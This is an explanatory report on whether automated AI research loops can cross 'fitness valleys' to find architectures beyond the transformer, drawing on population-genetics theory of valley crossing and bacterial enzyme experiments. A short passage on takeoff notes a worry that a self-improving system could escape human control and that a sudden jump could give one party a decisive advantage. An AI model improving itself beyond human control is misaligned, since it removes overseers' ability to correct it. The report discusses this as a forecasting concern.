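# Fitness valleys and sudden architectural jumps in automated AI research

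## The question and the ideas it rests on

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. A program, usually a language model that can write and run code, proposes a change to a model's design, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Almost all of today's language models share one basic design, the transformer. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and it displaced an older and quite different family of networks. If AI agents test thousands of changes to transformers, will they only make better transformers, or will they also find a design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from its predecessors?

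Biologists have studied a similar question since the 1930s. Evolution also produces changes and keeps the ones that work, and a species can reach a state where every small change is harmful even though a much better combination of genes exists. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread through populations, has results on how often and by what routes populations escape that state. Those results apply to AI only as far as automated research resembles evolution, so it helps to start with what an automated system changes and how it selects what to keep.

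### Architectures, and what the transformer changed

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its architecture is the choice of operations and how they connect. Its weights are numbers used in those operations, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Training doesn't change the architecture, so a person (or now an agent) has to choose it beforehand, along with the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights.

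The predecessors of the transformer were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running summary. As the primer *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network cannot compute its summary at one word until it has the summary at the previous word, so parallel hardware helps little and training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The summary also tends to lose information from early in the text. To fix this, researchers added attention, a mechanism that lets the network look directly at other positions in the text. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The resulting network, the transformer, compares all pairs of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, but it can do the comparisons in parallel. It translated better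 than the best earlier systems after less training.

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, said in a talk reported by VentureBeat that researchers before the transformer were endlessly tweaking recurrent networks for small gains. Once the transformer arrived, that work suddenly seemed irrelevant. Jones worries that the field is now doing the same with transformers. An automated system could lessen or worsen this problem, depending on how it searches.

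### How an automated search loop works

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a deliberately small example in March 2026. In the setup that Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes, an agent may edit a single file, which holds the model's architecture and its training procedure. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent reads the code and the earlier results, and writes a change.
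2. The modified program trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. A fixed test scores the model on text it has not seen. The score is in bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, and lower is better.
4. If the score improved, the change stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent discards it.

That comes to about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy left the loop running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the loop ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. VentureBeat described the changes as additive, meaning that their gains added up.

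Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a good architecture within a set of possible designs. This set is called the search space, and traditionally people fixed it in advance. Karpathy called the older NAS "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code. The two approaches do differ in whether the search space is fixed. *Large Discovery Models* (2026), which builds on autoresearch, treats the search space as growing when the agent invents a new mechanism, which adds dimensions along which that mechanism can be varied.

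But an agent tends to write only some of what it can write. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models' architecture proposals often lean toward a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) started the same kind of loop from a transformer. Two of the changes that helped most broadly, a more efficient form of attention and a gated layer, were already well established in the literature.

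The five-minute score is also only a stand-in for what researchers care about. Wijaya trained 20 varied architectures on molecular data for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So a loop that relies on the five-minute score will sometimes discard a design that only needed longer training.

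### The fitness landscape

Suppose a model's design has just two switches, A and B, and an experiment may flip one of them. Higher scores are better.

| Switch A | Switch B | Score, first version | Score, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 10 | 10 |
| on | off | 8 | 10 |
| off | on | 7 | 10 |
| on | on | 15 | 15 |

In the first version, flipping either switch alone lowers the score, but flipping both raises it. A loop that starts with both switches off tries A, which lowers the score to 8, and discards the change. It then tries B, which lowers the score to 7, and discards that too. However long it runs, it never reaches the score of 15 that it would get with both switches on.

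The table is a small fitness landscape, a map that gives every possible design a score and shows which designs are one change apart. *Landscape analysis for explainable optimization* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2024) defines a fitness landscape as a set of designs *X*, a function *N* that lists the neighbours of each design, and a score *f*. A design *x* is a local optimum if *f(y)* ≤ *f(x)* for every neighbour *y* in *N(x)*, which means that no single allowed change improves it, though better designs may exist further away. The design with both switches off is a local optimum. The two designs that score 8 and 7 form a fitness valley, a stretch of worse designs between a local optimum and a better design.

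In the second version of the table, one switch alone does nothing. The designs that score 10 make up a plateau, a stretch of equally good designs that costs nothing to cross. A search that accepts ties can wander over a plateau until it happens on the 15. Karpathy's loop rejects ties, so strictly speaking it would stay put here as well. (In practice training results contain some random noise, so a useless change will sometimes score slightly better by luck, and the loop will keep it.)

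In genetics, epistasis means that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. In this report, sign epistasis means that changes which are harmful or useless alone are beneficial together, as in both versions of the table. Geneticists often use the term more broadly, for any change that can be beneficial or harmful depending on context. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* uses the geneticists' stricter term, reciprocal sign epistasis, for the first version, where each change is harmful alone.

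The transformer probably contains an example. A recurrent network gets the order of the words by processing them in sequence, so removing only the recurrence loses most of the information about order. Transformers get the order from position vectors, extra numbers that mark where each word stands. Adding these to a recurrent network should gain little, since it already has the order. The two changes therefore help when made together. This is an inference from how the parts work, and it does not show that the inventors had to pass through a worse design, because they could make both changes at once.

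Which designs count as local optima depends on which moves the search allows, as Liefooghe and Verel stress. If an experiment may flip two switches at once, the valley in the table disappears. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of flips. A design with 100 switches has 100 single flips, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At 100 experiments a night, a blind search gets through the single flips in one night and the pairs in about seven weeks, but needs more than four years for the triples. An agent that understands why two changes belong together can skip nearly all of these experiments, but one that mostly repeats familiar patterns can't, at least where the right combination is unfamiliar.

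The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape in 1932. He thought that real landscapes have a great many separate peaks, and that the central problem of evolution is therefore how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one. Dietrich and Skipper (2015), in *A Shifting Terrain*, recount that the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher disagreed, holding that landscapes with more dimensions have fewer peaks and that a single peak with ridges along it was more likely.

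The two-switch example can illustrate Fisher's point if we add a third switch, C. If flipping C first raises the score from 10 to 11, flipping A could then raise it to 12, flipping B to 14, and turning C off again to 15. Every step is an improvement, so this path goes around the valley between the old design and the new one. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, restate the general result that reciprocal sign epistasis is necessary for a landscape to have several peaks, but not sufficient. Drawings of hills on a flat map make such detours easy to overlook. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, Wright drew landscapes in two dimensions even though he knew that one for a real species would need about 9,000 by a conservative estimate.

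Whether AI architectures lie in Wright's kind of landscape or Fisher's is an empirical question. Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company that Jones co-founded, expects that a leap to a new paradigm may at first "end up looking worse". Its example is neural networks, which by its account existed from the 1970s but began to beat the alternatives across many domains only in the mid-2010s. Computers became far faster and data far more plentiful in those decades, so a good part of the change came from existing designs scoring higher. This weakens the example, because it differs from crossing a valley in a fixed landscape.

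### Large design steps, large performance steps and faster progress

People who call AI progress "sudden" or "discontinuous" can mean a large step in design, a large step in performance, or a faster rate of progress. Each can happen without the other two, but the transformer makes them easy to confuse because it was a new design that also performed better.

After transformers had taken over language modelling, Stephen Merity built a mostly recurrent model with a single attention unit. According to *Language Modeling on One GPU*, it nearly matched the best results of the time after less than a day of training on one graphics processor. Going from the transformer to this model was roughly as large a design step as the 2017 move from recurrent models to the transformer, but in the opposite direction. Performance hardly changed, and the field kept using transformers.

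**A large step in performance.** The *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was mainly a much bigger iron steamship, and its size record stood for about forty years, so the pace of shipbuilding did not increase. An AI company could make a similar jump in performance by suddenly using far more computation on an unchanged architecture.

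**A faster rate of progress.** The 20 changes from Karpathy's two-day run cut the time to train a model to a fixed standard from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. If they contributed equally, each saved a bit under 0.6%. None of them replaced the transformer, and a person might have found any one of them. Nobody measured how long a person would have needed to find all 20, but the run did 700 experiments in two days, far more than one researcher does by hand. A company that ran automated experiments like these all year could progress much faster without any single step standing out.

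"Jump" here means a single design change that at once delivers several years of progress at the previous rate. The measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. One of its examples is a sudden rise in the strength of chess programs in 2007, worth a bit over five years. That rise counts as a jump here only if a single design change caused it.

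The definition does not require the change to be radical. A one-line edit would qualify if its effect were large enough. Merity's recurrent model was unusual but does not meet the definition.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on what counts as the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses an average over earlier data, on either a linear or an exponential trend, and that choice involves some judgment. Suppose a measure has been improving by 10 points a year, and one new design adds 40 points. That is a jump, because it is four years of progress at once. If 40 separate changes add one point each over a year instead, progress has become four times as fast, but there was no jump. If progress had already sped up to 40 points a year, the same new design would be worth only one year of progress, so it wouldn't be a jump either. So if automated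 research speeds up ordinary improvement, a discovery has to be bigger to count as a jump.

Forecasters care about jumps mainly because they would affect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. When progress comes in small steps, people can extrapolate the trend and test their safety methods on systems only slightly weaker than the next ones. The trend would give little warning of a jump, and whoever found it might for a while have something nobody else had. AI Impacts says a discontinuity would make a decisive strategic advantage more likely, meaning a lead big enough to let one party dominate the rest. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected historical cases to judge whether to expect a discontinuity in AI. In connection with autoresearch, Kahn raises the further worry that a system that keeps improving its own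 code and training could get out of human control. Karpathy's agent tuned a different and much smaller model, not itself.

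## Population genetics: how often a population crosses a valley

Karpathy's loop keeps only the best design it has found, so it almost never enters a valley. An evolving population holds many variants at once, and luck partly determines which of them leave descendants. A harmful variant can therefore survive for a while. If one of its descendants gets the right second change in that time, the improved variant can spread. Population geneticists have worked out how often this happens. The rate depends heavily on population size, and a bigger population doesn't always cross a valley faster.

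### Mutation, selection, drift and fixation

The models below mostly describe a population of constant size *N* that reproduces without sex, as bacteria do. A mutation is a random copying error that makes a child differ from its parent, and μ is the chance of one particular mutation per birth. Fitness is the number of offspring an individual can expect, relative to the original type. An advantage of *s* = 0.1 means 10% more offspring, and a disadvantage of δ = 0.01 means 1% fewer. Selection is the increase in fitter types' share of the population over generations because of these differences.

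Drift is the change in a mutation's frequency that comes from luck. Some individuals leave no offspring and others leave several, whatever their fitness, so the number of copies of a mutation rises and falls at random. In a small population it can easily reach 0 or *N*. When it reaches *N*, every member carries the mutation, and geneticists say the mutation has fixed.

A new mutation starts as a single copy. If it has no effect on fitness, its chance of fixing is 1/*N*, since each of the *N* individuals is equally likely to end up as the ancestor of everyone. For a mutation with advantage *s*, Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, use the standard formula:

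chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

For a beneficial mutation in a large population, this probability is close to 2*s*. So even a mutation that gives 10% more offspring dies out about four times in five, usually while only a few individuals carry it. For a harmful mutation, *s* is negative, and the probability falls steeply as *N* grows. If the mutation reduces offspring by 1%, the probability is about 0.3% in a population of 100 and about 4 in 100 billion in a population of 1,000.

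### Three routes, depending on population size

The simplest valley requires two mutations. Single mutants carry the first mutation and have a fitness disadvantage δ, while double mutants carry both and have an advantage *s*ᵥ. If δ is 0, the valley is a plateau. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long the crossing takes for every population size. To keep the problem tractable, they initially assumed that the mutations must occur in a fixed order and that any other mutation is strongly harmful.

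A small population usually crosses a valley by sequential fixation. The first mutation spreads by drift until every individual carries it, even though it lowers fitness, and the whole population stays less fit until the second mutation, which selection favours, arises and spreads. On a plateau, where the first mutation is neutral, the waiting time for the first step does not depend on population size. New single mutants appear *N*μ times per generation and each fixes with probability 1/*N*, so the first mutation fixes at a rate of μ per generation.

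In a larger population, a harmful mutation has almost no chance of fixing. Single mutants still keep appearing, and each founds a lineage (the mutant and all its descendants) that lasts for some generations before dying out. Occasionally, a member of such a lineage acquires the second mutation before that happens, and the double mutant then replaces the rest of the population. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, called this stochastic tunnelling and calculated its rate for large populations. Few individuals are in the valley at any time, so the population's average fitness barely dips before it rises.

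Once *N*μ exceeds 1, new single mutants appear in every generation. Selection removes them about as fast as mutation produces them, so in a deep valley roughly *N*μ/δ of them are present at any moment. Weissman and colleagues call this regime semi-deterministic because only the arrival of a successful double mutant is still random. In still larger populations, double mutants also appear in every generation. The crossing time then falls only with the logarithm of *N*, because the double mutants take most of that time to spread.

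### The tunnelling rate

A population in the tunnelling regime starts successful crossings at a rate of

*N* · μᵢ · *p* per generation, where *p* = −δ + √(δ² + 4μᵥ*s*ᵥ).

Here μᵢ is the rate of the first mutation, so *N*μᵢ is the number of new single mutants per generation. μᵥ is the rate of the second mutation in a single mutant, and *p* is the chance that a new single mutant founds a lineage that produces a successful double mutant. This is the version in Ochs and Desai. The one in Weissman and colleagues is half as large, because in their model a beneficial mutation has a chance of about *s* of fixing, instead of 2*s*.

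The formula for *p* has two useful limits:

- **Plateau or very shallow valley**, with δ much smaller than 2√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ): *p* ≈ 2√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ).
- **Deep valley**, with δ much larger than 2√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ): *p* ≈ 2μᵥ*s*ᵥ/δ.

Weissman and colleagues give a rough argument for both. On a plateau, a lineage has a chance of about 1/*T* of surviving for *T* generations, and if it does, it grows to about *T* members. It therefore has about *T*² opportunities for the second mutation (*T* members for *T* generations). Each opportunity has a chance of about μᵥ*s*ᵥ of producing a successful double mutant, leaving out factors of 2. So a lineage is likely to succeed once *T*² reaches 1/(μᵥ*s*ᵥ), or after about 1/√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ) generations. The chance of lasting that long is about √(μᵥ*s*ᵥ), which is the plateau limit apart from the 2.

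In a deep valley, selection almost always keeps a lineage from growing beyond 1/δ members. A lineage has a chance of about δ of reaching that size, and one that does provides about 1/δ² opportunities. The product of δ, 1/δ² and μᵥ*s*ᵥ is μᵥ*s*ᵥ/δ.

Comparing δ with 2√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ) also shows when a fitness disadvantage is too small to matter. If selection would take more generations to remove a lineage than the lineage takes to succeed, the valley is in effect a plateau. Similarly, a slightly beneficial first mutation behaves like a neutral one if the double mutant tends to arise before the benefit has had much effect. Whether the single mutant is slightly more or less fit than the original type therefore makes almost no difference to the crossing rate.

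### A worked example

Suppose *N* = 100,000, every mutation rate is 10⁻⁶, and the double mutant has an advantage of *s*ᵥ = 0.1. New single mutants appear at a rate of *N*μᵢ = 0.1 per generation, or one every ten generations. The dividing line between shallow and deep valleys, 2√(μᵥ*s*ᵥ), is about 0.0006.

With a fitness disadvantage of δ = 0.01, the valley is deep and *p* is about 0.00002. Roughly 50,000 single mutants fail for every one that succeeds. One arises every ten generations, so the wait is about 500,000 generations. With δ = 0, *p* is about 0.0006, so it takes only about 1,600 single mutants, or about 16,000 generations. The successful lineage then drifts on the plateau for about another 2,000 generations before it produces the double mutant. A 1% disadvantage thus makes the crossing about 30 times slower.

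The same formulas, together with those for sequential fixation and for very large populations, give the following approximate crossing times in generations:

| Population size | Valley with a 1% cost | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 million | 500 | 300 |

A larger population never crosses the plateau more slowly than a smaller one. In the valley, a population of 1,000 crosses much more slowly than one of 100, because it is too large for the harmful mutation to fix and too small to produce many lineages that might tunnel. Populations switch from sequential fixation to tunnelling at about 350 individuals in the valley and 1,600 on the plateau.

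Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations of individual organisms, averaging 500 runs for each set of parameters. The two agreed closely, including at most of the transitions between regimes. The largest discrepancy was about 30%, on a plateau with *N*μ close to 1.

These figures are averages, and individual waits vary widely. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition in a stochastic population* (Bovier, Coquille and Smadi, 2019) proved for a related model that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution when mutations are rare enough. With such a distribution, the time already waited doesn't change the expected time remaining, so a population that has spent 400,000 generations at the edge of the deep valley still has an average of 500,000 to go. A population with this average wait has a 5% chance of crossing within the first 26,000 generations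 and a 5% chance of not having crossed after 1.5 million.

The crossing itself is quick. In the deep valley, a successful lineage typically lasts about 1/δ = 100 generations before it produces the double mutant, which then needs another hundred or so to take over. An observer would see fitness stay flat for hundreds of thousands of generations and then jump within a few hundred, and could not predict the timing of the jump from the flat period.

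### Wider valleys and multiple routes

If the better design needs three mutations instead of two, the population must pass through two kinds of intermediate. The added difficulty depends almost entirely on the valley's depth. In a deep valley, Weissman and colleagues find that each additional intermediate multiplies the chance of success by μ/δ. With the numbers above, this factor is 1 in 10,000, so the average wait rises from 500,000 generations to 5 billion.

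On a plateau the penalty is much smaller. A single mutant succeeds if it produces a double mutant that will itself succeed, so the square-root formula applies twice, one root inside the other. The third mutation then multiplies the chance of success by (μ/*s*)^(1/4), or about 1/18, and the wait rises only from 16,000 generations to about 280,000. A neutral lineage that happens to grow very large produces many double mutants, so chance matters mostly in the first step. The population must be large enough for such lineages to stay a minority, and 100,000 is only a few times the minimum here.

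The example so far has had one route to one better design. Suppose instead that, after the first mutation, any of *M* different second mutations would complete a useful combination. In a deep valley this multiplies the crossing rate by *M*. On a plateau it multiplies the rate by only √*M*, because the lineages that succeed are the few that last a long time, and those would probably have found a useful combination anyway. With 100 possible combinations, crossings become 100 times as frequent in the deep valley and 10 times as frequent on the plateau.

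Weissman and colleagues use this to question the usual assumption that evolution proceeds mostly by single beneficial mutations. On a plateau, given that the first mutation has occurred, a two-mutation improvement is about √(μ/*s*) times as likely to succeed as a one-mutation improvement of the same size. In the example that is about 1 in 300, far higher than the 1 in a million you might expect from the rate of the second mutation alone. There are also far more pairs of mutations than single mutations. If enough of the pairs are useful, pairs could arrive first, especially near a local optimum where few useful single mutations are left. But the argument depends on how many pairs are useful, and Weissman and colleagues say that very little is known about this. The number can't be derived mathematically, and experiments on real organisms have only begun to measure it.

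### When an easier improvement is available

In the example, the population could improve only by crossing the valley. Usually some ordinary improvement is also available, and it may take over first. Ochs and Desai studied the simplest version of this competition, in which a population can either acquire a single uphill mutation with a small advantage *s*ᵤ or cross a valley to a double mutant with a larger advantage *s*ᵥ. They assume that an individual with mutations from both routes is very unfit, so whichever type fixes first determines the outcome.

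Suppose an uphill mutation with *s*ᵤ = 0.002 is also available in the worked example with the 1% fitness disadvantage. It arises 0.1 times per generation, and each copy has a 2*s*ᵤ = 0.004 chance of surviving drift, so a successful copy arises after about 2,500 generations on average. The valley route takes about 500,000 generations, so it would succeed first only about 0.5% of the time.

A double mutant has some extra time to arise, though, because a mutation with such a small advantage spreads slowly. For about ln(*Ns*ᵤ)/*s*ᵤ ≈ 2,600 generations, many individuals of the original type remain and can produce single mutants. A double mutant that arises in this period can still take over, because it is fitter than the uphill type. This raises the chance of crossing the valley by roughly another 0.5 percentage points, to about 1%. So an improvement of 0.2% nearly always prevents one of 10%,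 because it needs only one mutation.

Applying the paper's formulas to other population sizes gives:

| Population size | Chance that the valley route wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 million | about 50% |
| 100 million | over 99% |

Ochs and Desai call a population "greedy" if it takes the immediate gain and gives up the larger one, and they find that populations of intermediate size are the greediest. In a small population drift is strong, so the harmful mutation sometimes fixes before the beneficial one does. As the population grows, this stops happening and tunnelling becomes the main way across the valley. The rates of tunnelling and of the uphill mutation are both proportional to *N*, so the odds of tunnelling first stay about the same from 1,000 individuals to well beyond 10,000.

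The odds change once the population is large enough to have both kinds of single mutant all the time. Increasing *N* further then no longer shortens the wait for the uphill mutation to appear. The mutation still needs about ln(*s*ᵤ/μᵤ)/*s*ᵤ generations to take over, where μᵤ is its mutation rate, and this hardly depends on *N*. But the number of double mutants that arise keeps growing in proportion to *N*. With *N* = 100 million, there are about 10,000 valley single mutants at any moment, and they produce a double mutant that will survive drift about once every 500 generations. Seven or eight such double mutants are expected in the roughly 3,800 generations the uphill mutation needs to take over, and one is enough to cross the valley.

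Ochs and Desai put this into a single quantity, Γ. The chance that the valley route wins is 1 − e^(−2*N*Γ), with

Γ = μᵢμᵥ*s*ᵥγ/*s*ᵤ.

The factor γ depends mainly on the valley's depth and is roughly ln(*s*ᵤ/μᵤ)/δ for a deep valley. The valley route becomes likely when *N* is on the order of 1/Γ, or about 27 million in the example. *N*Γ predicted the outcome well across a wide range of mutation rates and fitness losses and gains in Wright–Fisher simulations, the standard model of drift in a population of fixed size.

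Γ contains the product of two mutation rates because a double mutant needs both mutations in the same lineage, so the threshold grows roughly as 1/μ². If all the mutation rates in the example fall by a factor of 10, the threshold rises from 27 million to about 2 billion. The increase is a factor of 76 rather than 100 because γ also contains the logarithm of a mutation rate. With two intermediates the threshold grows roughly as 1/μ³, and each further intermediate adds roughly another factor of 1/μ, although Ochs and Desai note that their approximation fails for wide valleys unless the population is unrealistically large. They also point to earlier simulations by Szendro and colleagues on a landscape measured in the laboratory. In those simulations, evolution became more predictable as populations grew past a size proportional to 1/μ, and less predictable again past a size proportional to 1/μ²,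 where double mutants become common.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that taking the uphill step permanently closes the valley route. If the uphill mutation were compatible with the valley mutations, taking it first would only delay the crossing. The second is that there is one valley and one uphill mutation. In the tunnelling regime, the rates of separate routes add up, so 200 valleys like the one in the example would together match the rate of the single uphill mutation. How greedy a population is therefore depends on the number of valleys and uphill mutations available, as well as on population size.

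### Subdivision, recombination and uneven luck

Wright believed that a species split into small, partly isolated groups would find higher peaks more easily. His theory also relied on successful groups growing and sending out more migrants. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, left those effects out to test whether subdivision with migration is enough to make higher peaks easier to find. In their model, the groups (demes) are all the same size, and individuals from different demes occasionally swap places.

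Dividing a population into demes can be enough to make it cross a valley faster. One condition is that the demes are small enough to cross by sequential fixation. At best, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest deme, and with *D* demes the fastest is about *D* times as fast as a typical one. If the demes are large enough to tunnel, subdivision gains nothing, because an undivided population *D* times their size also tunnels *D* times as fast as a single deme.

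The other condition is an intermediate migration rate. If migration is too frequent, the demes behave like one large population, in which the harmful mutation can't fix. If it is too rare, the double mutant takes over one deme and then needs a very long time to reach the others. A range of rates between these extremes allows the full gain, and Bitbol and Schwab find smaller but still substantial gains over a wider range.

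In the worked example, an undivided population of 1,000 needs about 50 million generations to cross the valley with a 1% drop in fitness. If it is split into ten demes of 100, each deme would need about 3 million generations alone, so the fastest needs somewhat under 400,000, including the wait for its second mutation. With suitable migration, the subdivided population therefore crosses more than 100 times as fast. Splitting a population of 100,000 into ten demes of 10,000 gives no speedup, because each deme tunnels and the fastest needs the same 500,000 generations as the undivided population.

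Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can also produce a double mutant. A parent with one mutation and a parent with the other can have a child with both, so no single lineage has to acquire them one after the other. But recombination also breaks the pair up. While double mutants are rare, they mate almost only with the original type, and many of their children inherit just one of the mutations. If this happens in a larger share of births than the advantage *s*ᵥ can make up for, the double mutant can't spread. Recombination therefore speeds up the crossing when it is rare and slows it down when it is frequent. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, report that it can change the crossing time by up to several orders of magnitude relative to an asexual population.

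Recombination is more likely to carry a population across a valley when the genotypes it combines are common. *Recombination and peak jumping* contrasts two cases. In an ordinary two-mutation valley, both kinds of single mutant are rare, so they seldom meet. In the worked example, each would make up about 1 in 10,000 of a large population. The other case has four mutations. The first two form one local optimum and the last two form another. All four together are fitter still, but most of the combinations in between have low fitness. In a subdivided population, some groups settle on one optimum and some on the other, so both pairs of mutations become common. Once migrants mix, recombination can join the two pairs in a single step. Without recombination, the same population would wait a very long time to get all four mutations together.

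Non-genetic differences between cells can also affect how often a population crosses a valley. Genetically identical cells divide at different speeds, and some of these differences last for several generations, for example because of chemical marks on the DNA. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated 100 cells facing a valley in which the first mutation lowers fitness by 5%. They gave each cell small random changes in fitness that it passed on for a limited number of divisions. Changes that lasted about ten generations or less did not affect the crossing rate. Longer-lasting changes sped up crossing because the harmful mutation sometimes arose in an unusually fit cell, whose descendants inherited its advantage. The harmful mutation then fixed more often, so the gain came from sequential fixation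 rather than tunnelling. The benefit was greatest in medium-sized populations, since tunnelling was already the fastest route in populations of thousands of cells or more. A more recent paper, *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, derives an exact mathematical result for valley crossing with such noise and also concludes that the noise can speed it up.

The timing of mutations matters even if their total number stays the same. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* (Graser, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a steady mutation rate with one that is *k* times as high for a fraction 1/*k* of the time and zero otherwise. A crossing that needs two mutations in quick succession becomes *k*² times as likely during a burst, and bursts fill 1/*k* of the time, so on average it is *k* times as frequent. For *n* + 1 mutations the factor is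 *k*ⁿ. These factors are limits for very low mutation rates. With *k* = 50 and a 2% fitness disadvantage, two-step crossings became 49.4 times as frequent and three-step crossings about 2,440 times, close to the limits of 50 and 2,500.

Graser and colleagues simulated a small population on a landscape that changed from time to time. Moderate bursts raised average fitness, but strong ones lowered it. During a strong burst the population tended to fall off the peaks it had found, and between bursts it was slow to pick up ordinary improvements.

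Because environments change, a mutation may be harmful in one season and harmless in the next. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) extends the theory to an environment that cycles through fixed phases. If the intermediates are unfit in every phase, it is fairly simple to calculate the crossing rate phase by phase, because successful crossings are rare but quick enough to fall within a single phase. The calculation is harder if an intermediate can grow during one phase, even if it declines on average over the whole cycle. The paper treats the case of one such "pit stop" separately.

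### Repeated crossings and diminishing gains

All of these results are about one valley. A population that crosses it may climb to a new local optimum and get stuck again, so its long-run progress depends on how the waits change from one optimum to the next. Guo, Vucelja and Amir studied this in *Stochastic tunneling across fitness valleys* (2019), using a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets.

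Guo and colleagues model a genome of 200 sites, each with two possible states. Fitness is the sum of random contributions from single sites and from pairs of sites, with each site interacting with about 5% of the others. Some of these interactions conflict. For example, a site may do best in the same state as two others, while those two do best in opposite states. No arrangement satisfies every interaction, so the landscape has many local optima. The population is large and mutations are rare. It acquires single beneficial mutations while any are available, and at a local optimum it can escape only by tunnelling to a fitter double mutant. Escapes are too rare to simulate repeatedly, so Guo and colleagues mapped the states that the population could reach from its starting point and calculated the probability of each transition.

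In the model, fitness levels off at the first local optimum unless the population can tunnel. Tunnelling lets fitness keep rising, but in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took. If one gain takes 1 million generations and the next takes 10 million, the third takes 100 million.

In the model, the slowdown happens mostly because there are fewer ways out of each local optimum as fitness rises, rather than because each way out is harder to cross. The number of double mutations that improve on a local optimum falls exponentially with fitness, so the average time the population is stuck grows exponentially. At any point, the population has spent most of the elapsed time in its last few optima, so fitness grows as the logarithm of time. Guo and colleagues got a similar curve when they replaced the crossing probabilities with random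 ones, which supports the view that the falling number of ways out causes the slowdown.

The logarithmic curve is an average over many possible histories. Any single history consists of long flat stretches and sudden rises. A crossing often makes several ordinary beneficial mutations available, and the population quickly acquires them before it gets stuck again. In this model, progress never stops, but it comes in jumps that are further and further apart.

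How far this extends beyond the model depends on whether the supply of exits has to run down. In the model, the genome has a fixed number of sites and the environment never changes, so the landscape cannot gain dimensions and its peaks cannot move. The interactions between genes are also random. Guo and colleagues point out that genes might instead be connected so that beneficial mutations keep turning harmful ones into beneficial ones. The population might then keep finding single-step improvements and seldom need to cross a valley.

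## Experiments: how common valleys are and whether populations cross them

The crossing times above apply to a population already at the edge of a valley. How often populations reach one depends on the landscape. To find out, biologists make every combination of a few mutations and measure the fitness of each. They also let populations evolve and then check whether the successful lineages crossed a valley.

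### Thirty-two versions of one enzyme

Many bacteria survive penicillin and related drugs with an enzyme that breaks the drugs down. Five mutations in the gene for one such enzyme together raise resistance to cefotaxime, a newer drug, by a factor of about 100,000. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues built all 32 combinations of these mutations in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand with each one.

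Five mutations can occur in 120 orders. Natural selection can follow an order only if every step raises drug resistance, and in 102 of the 120, at least one step does not. Four of the five mutations are useless or harmful in some combinations. For example, M182T has no significant effect alone, but it multiplies resistance by more than 20 in an enzyme that already has G238S. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable, and M182T restores the stability.

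Even so, this landscape has only one peak. From each of the other 31 combinations, some single mutation raises resistance, so a population never has to cross a valley. It only has to acquire the mutations in an order in which each one raises resistance.

A search loop could still get stuck here if it never retried a change it had rejected. Suppose a loop tries each of the five mutations once, in random order, and keeps those that raise resistance. It has a 15% chance of ending up with all five, because only 18 of the 120 possible orders work. A loop that keeps retrying rejected changes always ends up with all five.

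The choice of mutations is one reason for caution. Weinreich and colleagues picked five already known to work well together, four of them at positions that matter in resistant bacteria from patients. A better enzyme on the far side of a deep valley would probably not have turned up in patients, so a study like this would likely miss it.

### A landscape with 514 peaks

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a much larger landscape without choosing a target in advance. They edited nine DNA letters in the gene for an *E. coli* enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, making nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. They then grew the variants together in a low dose of the drug and used DNA sequencing to track how common each one became, which gave a fitness value for 261,382 of them.

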